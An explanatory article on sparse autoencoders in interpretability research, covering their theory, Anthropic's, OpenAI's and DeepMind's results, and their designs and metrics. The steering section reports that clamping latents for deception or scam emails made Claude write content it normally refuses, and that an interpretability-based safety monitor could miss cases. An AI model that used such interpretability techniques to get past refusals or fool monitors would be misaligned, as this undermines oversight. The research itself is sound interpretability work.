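# The spread of sparse autoencoders across AI laboratories, 2023–2025, and its partial reversal

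## What a sparse autoencoder does and why researchers wanted one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a few active items from a long fixed list. People can then see which texts activate each item and try to name it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how. Between late 2023 and early 2025, the method spread from the AI company Anthropic and a small independent group to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and many academic groups. SAEs then did poorly in comparisons with simpler methods, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on them, though other work with SAEs continued.

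### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then uses the existing vectors to compute a new one for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers also contain neurons, units that each output a single number.

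Researchers can sometimes learn what a model represents by collecting the texts that activate each neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's first paper on SAEs, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way because its individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the later weights to match would change the coordinates without changing what the model computes.

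*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. Suppose a model represents each property of its input that it tracks (a feature, such as "this text is in Korean") as a direction in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If each feature is rare, few are active at once and the interference seldom does much harm.

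Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a tiny network, trained on synthetic data, that had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They thought superposition itself was likely to occur in real models too, but were much less sure that the neat geometry would.

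Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though nothing is in superposition. They had also trained networks that allowed only one active neuron at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. This persuaded them to stop trying to build readable models from scratch and instead look for feature directions in an ordinary model after training.

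### The method step by step

An SAE starts from one activation x, a vector of n numbers, and has m latents, where m is usually several times n or more. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its own direction and its own strength on each input. The encoder computes the strengths. For each latent it takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant (a bias), and replaces any negative result with zero:

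$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The decoder holds one direction $d_i$ of length 1 for each latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector, to give the rebuilt activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights, over a very large number of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues), to make the following loss small:

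$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is the sparsity penalty. Since no latent can be negative, the sum equals the L1 norm that most papers write here. λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a sparser code. Later designs mostly changed the sparsity penalty, some by capping the number of active latents directly.

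In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain why the directions must keep a fixed length. Otherwise, the SAE could double a direction's length and halve the latent's strength, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser.

A few terms recur in almost every paper. The dictionary is the full set of m latent directions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one of 4,096 most closely. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Papers often report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average activation. A dead latent no longer activates on any input. Its output is stuck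 at zero, so training can't revive it and it wastes space in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let x = (1.2, 1.6), leaving out the constants. The third direction alone rebuilds x at strength 2, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The first two directions together also rebuild it, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, which total 2.8. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, so they differ only in the penalty, which is 2λ for the single latent and 2.8λ for the pair.

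The loss is lowest when the third latent's strength is slightly below 2. At strength s, this latent adds (2 − s)² + λs to the loss, which is smallest at s = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best strength is 1.9, where the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38. The total is 0.39, compared with 0.40 for the perfect rebuild. The penalty therefore shrinks active latents below their proper strength as well as limiting how many are active.

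The encoder has to find the sparse code in a single pass. The overlaps of x with the three directions are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so an encoder that only measured overlap would activate all three latents. Training has to set the encoder's weights and biases so that they suppress the first two. Classical algorithms for this problem search for the best combination separately for each input. Bricken and colleagues tried several but preferred the weaker encoder, partly because it scales to huge datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger search might find features that the model itself cannot read.

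This arithmetic holds whether or not (0.6, 0.8) is a feature of the model. Suppose the model has only two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they often occur together in that proportion. Giving the combination its own latent still lowers the penalty. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* develops this objection in general form. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) say the method's fundamental premise is that good reconstruction and sparsity together will yield the model's own features, but this often failed in their tests. The premise is hard to check on a real model because, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. "Latent" and "feature" need to stay separate words because an SAE certainly has latents, but whether a given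 latent matches a feature of the model is an open question.

### Naming latents and putting them to use

A large dictionary has too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model instead. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, the model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the latent will be on other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the automated interpretation score.

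A latent with a good score may still not be useful for anything. Testing its usefulness requires a downstream task, whose success can be defined without mentioning interpretability (detecting harmful requests, for instance), and a baseline, a method that is simpler or needs fewer resources and that the new one has to beat. For detection, the usual baseline is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations with labelled examples. A sparse probe is limited to a few SAE latents. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a standard classifier to those.

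Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The direction can come from an SAE or from another source, such as the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. With an SAE, replacing the original activation x with an edited reconstruction would also discard whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the standard solution, which is to keep x and add only the change in each latent's strength multiplied by its direction.

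A transcoder is closely related to an SAE and also uses sparse latents. It takes the input to a component of the model and approximates that component's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to particular orientations within small patches of the visual field. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a code that represents natural images sparsely could account for these properties. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they then studied the case relevant to SAEs, in which the code has more elements than the input has dimensions and the elements overlap.

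Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied sparse coding to the meanings of ambiguous words. Older language software gave each word one vector, so "tie" had a single vector for the garment, the drawn match and the physical act. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with weights set by how common each sense is. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into invented words and compared the invented words' vectors with the predicted sums. For one widely used type of vector, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.91 with ten merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. They then used sparse coding to find about 2,000 shared directions, each standing for a topic such as clothing, and could build every word's vector from a few of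 them.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues then applied the method to a transformer, learning one dictionary for all twelve layers of the language model BERT. One of its directions tracked "left" as a verb of departure. At the input, this direction did not distinguish the word's senses, but by layer 4 its strength alone separated verb uses from the rest with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 out of 100, against 96.3 for a copy of BERT trained specially to tag parts of speech. This is thin evidence about dictionaries in general, because it covers one word and the simple classifier on top still needed labels. They also found unexpected patterns, such as a direction for measurements followed by a conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)".

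The direct forerunner of the 2023 papers was *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture. They made artificial activations from known feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. A plain SAE with the L1 penalty, much like the one above, recovered the directions almost completely over a nearly tenfold range of λ and with dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features. When λ was too low, though, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but missed the true directions, so even on artificial data, low reconstruction error didn't show that the SAE had found the right features. On a small six-layer language model, the diagnostics looked so different from those on the artificial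 data that the team couldn't tell whether the SAE had found the right directions. Sharkey later suspected that those SAEs had been trained too little. He went on to supervise the work of Cunningham and colleagues.

### Two hopes

Researchers wanted a dictionary of latents for two different purposes, and later disputes arose largely because they had different purposes in mind.

One reason researchers wanted sparse autoencoders was to list all of a model's features. Elhage and colleagues saw such a list as a promising way to gain confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Researchers could check it for dangerous features, including ones nobody had thought to test for. For this to work, the autoencoder's dictionary has to be complete, its latents have to match what the model actually uses, and the reconstruction error can't contain anything important. Elhage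 and colleagues recognized that nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and that a large model might need a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the layer it describes. They also had no settled definition of a feature. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular.

The other hope was for a rough exploratory tool. Yun and colleagues offered their dictionary as a way to visualise what a transformer represents, arguing that researchers can use a probe only to confirm structure they already suspect and have labelled. Latents need no labels, so a researcher can browse them and find something unexpected. An incomplete dictionary can still be useful for this, even if some of its latents are wrong or meaningless, as long as others provide leads that researchers can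 check by different means.

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models pointed towards the former. The answer determines whether an inventory of a model's features can be used to rule anything out, since a list of convenient descriptions can't. It matters much less to researchers who use features to find leads, who have more reason to worry that another method could find the same leads with fewer resources.

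## The first results and Anthropic's scaling to a production model

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 set off the wider interest in SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues, who worked at small research groups including EleutherAI and Apollo Research, posted theirs in September, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed on 4 October. The teams had worked in parallel, both asking whether an SAE's latents are easier to interpret than a model's neurons. In May 2024, Anthropic reported results from the same basic method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use.

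### Small open models

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models with public weights. They collected the activations by running the models on the Pile, a large public text dataset. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, or 1,024 for Pythia-70M.

To produce the automated interpretation scores, GPT-4 described each latent from five strongly activating passages, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activations on ten more, half of them strongly activating and half random. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, one described as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that the predictions correlated negatively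 with its actual activations.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the same procedure on 150 directions from each of several other sources: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) and independent component analysis (ICA, which looks for statistically independent directions). SAE latents scored far higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage over the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues thought SAEs might work less well in later layers, but they also suspected that the scoring was partly responsible, because latents in those layers are often best explained by their effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 was not given.

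In layers of neurons, many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but so many others were dead that there were sometimes fewer live ones than the neurons they were meant to replace.

The reconstructions lost a lot of information even in the residual stream. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Dictionaries smaller than the residual stream's dimension scored about as well as larger ones, although they reconstructed less of the activations, so a high average score did not show that a dictionary was complete.

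### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer they had trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. In such a model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its strength, so they could check whether the latent raised the probability of the tokens its description suggested. Of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary, they set aside 168 dead ones and 292 that were active on fewer than one text sample in a million.

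A member of the team then scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at passages from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look coherent if one sees only the passages that activate them most. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small, at 162 latents and neurons, and the annotator had a stake in the result, but the gap was large and latents also did better on two automated tests. In one of them, Claude judged from a description of a latent or neuron whether it made a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

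Readable latents could come from patterns in the text rather than from anything the model had learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. They also trained a second copy of the original model from a different random starting point. Most latents from the first model had a close counterpart in the second, with a median correlation of 0.72 between their activations, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both results are evidence that the SAE had picked up something about the trained model, though a direction can recur across models without being one of the units they compute with.

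It was harder to measure how much of the layer the latents explained. Replacing the layer's activations with reconstructions kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and reconstructions from the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. The team advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", since each further percentage point might require many more latents, and some latents might still mix several meanings when weakly active. The team had also looked for a single measure of SAE quality but hadn't found a satisfactory one.

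Bricken and colleagues also didn't know whether the method would work on large models. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model itself. They were still optimistic, because this looked like the kind of engineering problem that large AI companies know how to solve.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

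*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported Anthropic's attempt to scale SAEs to a production model. The team now included Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the September 2023 paper. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features and where training took less computation than on a layer of neurons. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size.

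The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents, meaning those that never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. This left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

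Many latents were far more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represented a broad range of coding errors. Other latents responded to the same subject in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. The team selected these examples, but also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote and tested the descriptions, and the latents again scored significantly higher on average.

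The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training data. The team estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion living latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Several broader latents can together identify a concept that has no latent of its own, so the reconstruction may still include it, but an auditor looking through a list of latents would not find it.

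Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. With the methods they had, finding the rest in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also listed problems that more computing power wouldn't solve. The L1 penalty made active latents systematically too weak, and a feature that the model spreads over several layers might be impossible to interpret properly from a single layer. More fundamentally, they trained the SAEs for accurate reconstruction and sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, and they couldn't tell how good a proxy it was.

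### Steering and the safety-related latents

The steering experiments attracted the most attention. Templeton and colleagues fixed a latent's strength at a chosen value, which they called clamping, and let the model continue. When they clamped the coding-error latent at a high value, the model produced an error message for code that had no errors. Given a faulty program and the same latent clamped far below zero, the model gave the output the program would have produced without its bug.

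Another latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic clamped it to ten times its highest observed strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude.

The paper also described latents related to possible harms, including deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons, scam emails and hidden backdoors in code. Clamping several of them changed the model's behaviour as their descriptions would suggest. For example, clamping the scam-email latent led the model to write an email it would normally refuse to write. In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. Clamping a latent for internal conflict made it reveal the word and explain that it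 couldn't forget.

Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a model can represent lies because it has read about them, and that steering may force it into behaviour it has been trained to resist. These results therefore don't mean that Claude was secretly planning to deceive anyone. Templeton and colleagues also wrote that their work did not show any of these latents to be useful for safety, only that many of them plausibly could be.

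Clamping a latent to several times its normal maximum is also a rather crude test of what it does at ordinary strengths. Setting an active latent to zero is more informative. Templeton and colleagues did this while the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents that most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany" related to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, all plausible steps towards the answer. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so looking only at the most active latents would have missed its role. They called the example somewhat cherry-picked. With a different wrong answer in place of "Albany", the same analysis could find latents related only broadly to trivia questions or geography, and for some other prompts it found no interesting intermediate steps.

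### Why the method was easy to copy

Training an SAE requires only ordinary unlabeled text and one loss function. Cunningham and colleagues typically used 5 to 50 million activations per run, which took less than an hour on a single graphics card, and they published their code. The Pythia models and the Pile were already public. A student could therefore reproduce the basic result, though not the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, without access to a large company's models or computers.

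Bricken and colleagues included advice on training SAEs in their paper and let readers browse every latent in their dictionaries. They also printed a comment by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, who had replicated the core results on another one-layer model. He released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and a rough training codebase for others to use. More than half of the latents in his replication were active very rarely, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction. He couldn't work out what this meant, and nobody else had explained it. When he tried to train the pattern away, it came back with a different shared direction.

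The output was also easy to appreciate without mathematics. Readers could look at a page of passages about the same subject, with the activating words highlighted, and quickly see what a latent seemed to represent. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post named after *Scaling Monosemanticity*, wrote of "big advances" and called latents for sycophantic and sarcastic praise "delightful". Newcomers can quickly see from such results that something has worked, but this also makes it easy to stop checking too early.

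### What reading examples leaves untested

Suppose a dataset contains 500 passages about biological weapons, and a latent activates on 50 of them and on nothing else. Its twenty strongest examples will all be about biological weapons, so a reader will probably label it "biological weapons", even though it misses 90% of the relevant passages. Top-activating examples can show that a latent is specific (the subject is present when the latent is active) but not that it is sensitive (the latent is active whenever the subject is present). A safety monitor that relied on this latent might therefore miss the passages that matter.

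Bricken and colleagues measured both specificity and sensitivity for a few latents whose subjects they could identify from the characters in the text. Their Arabic latent was very specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. But the latent failed to activate on several examples of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different latent activated instead. Its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a simple test for Arabic script. The corresponding correlations were 0.80 for a DNA latent, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of encoding data as text. Bricken and colleagues attributed the low base64 figure mostly to the test, which also counted other kinds of encoded strings. They had chosen these latents because they were easy to analyse, so the results are weak evidence about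 sensitivity in general.

Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty, since no list of characters identifies deception or a coding error. They confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but left the wider question to future work. Larger dictionaries may make the problem worse, because a broad latent in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. Someone who monitored only one of the eleven would miss whatever the other ten cover.

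### The missing comparison

By mid-2024, these experiments had shown that many latents looked meaningful and that some could steer a model's behaviour in the expected direction. None of the three papers had shown that SAEs beat a simpler method on a practical task.

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues tested an SAE on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with a different name in place of Bob's, then copied the strengths of selected latents from that run into the original one. They needed to change fewer SAE latents than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the altered sentence. This is evidence that the SAE isolated the relevant information more precisely than PCA did. However, completing such sentences does not require an SAE, and the team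 expected the result to carry over to other behaviours but did not show that it would.

For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues compared a latent with a direction computed from the same handful of positive and negative examples that had led them to it. The direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the passages that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the latent had succeeded. The latents therefore had a real advantage, but only in cases with very few examples. The SAE had also already gone through a long and expensive training run, whereas the alternative used only those few examples.

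Templeton and colleagues justified the expense of SAEs by arguing that a team trains an SAE once and then has millions of directions to choose from, while each probe may require its own dataset. They also valued the chance of finding something nobody would have thought to label, such as the internal-conflict latent. Both are sensible reasons to try SAEs, especially for exploration. But someone who already knows what to detect can often collect more than a handful of examples, and Templeton and colleagues did not claim that their result would hold against probes with more data. They wrote that it "remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice".

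## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind took up the method and competed on design

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both published new SAE designs between April and July 2024, and smaller groups soon added more. The designs differ mainly in how the encoder determines which latents are active. DeepMind started from a known fault in the L1 penalty.

### Shrinkage

In the worked example above, the L1 penalty reduced a latent's strength from 2 to 1.9 when λ was 0.2. More generally, a latent for a feature of strength g settles at g − λ/2. Every latent loses the same amount, so weak latents lose the largest share of their strength. At the same λ, a feature with strength 0.3 gets a latent with strength 0.2, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets no latent.

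Researchers call this shrinkage, or feature suppression. Statisticians already knew it from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same kind of penalty. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, analyzed it in SAEs and measured it in Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations.

To correct this, they trained an SAE as usual, froze its encoder, and then retrained the decoder without the penalty, along with a new scaling factor for each latent. In their tests, this cut the reconstruction error by about 9% and removed 24% of the extra perplexity caused by running the model on reconstructions. The simple formula implies that a feature's frequency shouldn't affect how much it shrinks, but the latents that needed the most rescaling tended to be the frequent ones.

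### What DeepMind wanted in April 2024

In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Neither goal specified a task on which SAEs should outperform a simpler method. The team did try building steering directions from SAE latents, which worked better than the original directions in some cases but proved difficult in others.

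The team reasonably set out to improve its sparse autoencoders before relying on them, but it needed a way to tell whether they had improved. Experiments on language models were slow, and nobody knew which features the autoencoders should find. The team looked for toy models that would avoid both problems, but one kind proved very hard to build and another was too simple to teach the team much about language models. The team was left with automated interpretation scores, which it considered useful but possibly biased, and what it called "cheap metrics like L0 and loss recovered".

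### Gated SAEs

The update also promised a paper on a new architecture that seemed to be a moderate improvement. This was the Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) described in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. An ordinary encoder does two jobs at once, since its output determines both whether a latent is active and how strong it is. The L1 penalty is necessary for the first job but distorts the second. A Gated SAE separates them:

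$$\pi = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}$$

$$z = \mathbf{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}\big)$$

The first line computes a gate value for each latent. In the second, the bracketed term is 1 for latents with a positive gate value and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To save parameters, each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned factor. The loss has three terms:

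$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert^2$$

The penalty now applies only to the gate values, so it no longer pulls down the strengths. The third term is needed because the gate's on-off step provides no gradient for training. It makes the gate values reconstruct x by themselves through a frozen copy of the decoder, so that the penalised values don't distort the real decoder.

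The team tested the design on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B, one of Google's open models. A training step for a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still reconstructed activations better at every site, and they eliminated shrinkage. At many sites, they needed only half as many active latents to match the ordinary SAEs' reconstruction quality.

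However, shrinkage explained only a small part of the gain. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary SAE's directions and learned only new scales and shifts for its latents, this corrected the latents' strengths but left most of the gap. The L1 penalty had apparently also led ordinary SAEs to learn worse directions, which rescaling could not fix.

### The reconstruction–sparsity plot

These comparisons used what became the field's standard plot. Each trained SAE is one point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and reconstruction quality on the vertical axis. Training several SAEs with different values of λ gives a curve, because a sparser code usually reconstructs less well. Researchers call one design a Pareto improvement over another if its curve is better at every L0.

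Some papers plot the squared error itself. Others replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Loss recovered puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{zero} - \ell_{SAE}}{\ell_{zero} - \ell_{model}}$$

Here ℓ_model is the model's normal prediction loss, ℓ_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions in place, and ℓ_zero is its loss when researchers set the same activations to zero.

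Such plots are easy to make and need no human judgement, but an SAE can score well on them and still be useless. DeepMind's team therefore had raters judge 342 latents without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The raters were team members or their colleagues, and the team reasonably concluded that the two designs were about equally interpretable. It also warned that a latent's interpretability might be only weakly related to its usefulness for steering or for tracing a model's computations.

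### OpenAI's TopK design

In June 2024, OpenAI published a design with no sparsity penalty at all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, revived a rule from 2013 that keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Here b_pre is the constant vector the decoder adds back at the end. TopK has no penalty pushing the active latents below their best strength. The team checked this by fixing which latents were active and searching for strengths that would reconstruct the activation better. The search tended to raise the strengths in ordinary SAEs but not in TopK ones. TopK also lets researchers choose L0 directly, since it equals k, instead of training with several values of λ to see what L0 each produces. On GPT-2 small, an older,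 much smaller OpenAI model, TopK reconstructed better than an ordinary SAE at the same L0 and about as well as a Gated one.

Dead latents were the other obstacle to large dictionaries. Almost two thirds of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% without countermeasures. To reduce this, they started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent initially responded to the same direction it wrote. They also added a second loss, called AuxK, which trains the most promising dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the active latents, e = x − x̂. The AuxK loss typically has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to the computation.

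With these changes, the team trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activity from GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, taken from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. Only 7% of the latents ended up dead. The run required custom code that skipped calculations for inactive latents and split the SAE into 512 parts.

Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But when the researchers looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, a large fraction did not have a single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4. They had used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

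### Scaling laws

Language-model developers use scaling laws to predict how much a larger training run will help. Gao and colleagues looked for similar laws for SAEs. The lowest error they could reach with a given amount of computation followed a power law, except in the smallest SAEs. They considered this a questionable guide because an SAE is meant to produce good latents, and a larger dictionary can reduce the error more easily whether or not its latents are better.

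They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary required about 57% more tokens. The 16-million-latent SAE was too expensive to train that far. For the others, the final error fitted a formula that simplifies to:

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

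L is the share of the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. At k = 32, a dictionary ten times larger reduces the first term by about 31%. The second term, about 0.20 at k = 32, does not depend on n. If the formula continued to hold, even an enormous dictionary with 32 active latents would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise that a dictionary can hardly capture. Larger language models in the GPT-4 family also needed more latents to reach the same error.

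### Measures beyond reconstruction

Gao and colleagues wrote that better reconstruction at a given sparsity was not the real goal, and they proposed four other measures. One was the model's prediction loss when it ran on reconstructed activations. Another was how well the best single latent predicted each label in 61 yes-or-no classification datasets, on properties such as sentiment or language. This test takes little compute, but it assumes that the researchers have correctly guessed which features a model ought to have.

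For the third measure, the team looked for a simple text pattern that would predict when each latent was active, matching most of its activations but not unrelated text. On an earlier automated measure, the explanation "stop" had scored highly for a unit that responded only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Checking English explanations thoroughly with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the team used a program that could find only short word patterns.

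The fourth measure was how narrowly a latent affected the output. Setting one latent to zero in GPT-2 small changed the predictions for the equivalent of 10–14% of possible tokens, compared with 60% for a coordinate of the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four. The effect of k depended on the measure, so a researcher choosing k would have to decide which measure to trust. With more active latents, the word patterns explained them less well, but the classification results improved and the effects on the output became narrower. These trends broke down at k = 512, which is not far below the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

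### Ranking SAEs without a pass mark

The GPT-4 experiment also showed that a high percentage of recovered loss can hide a substantial drop in performance. When the team replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Prediction loss falls slowly as training grows, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability. The drop is still large for a method meant to show what GPT-4 is doing.

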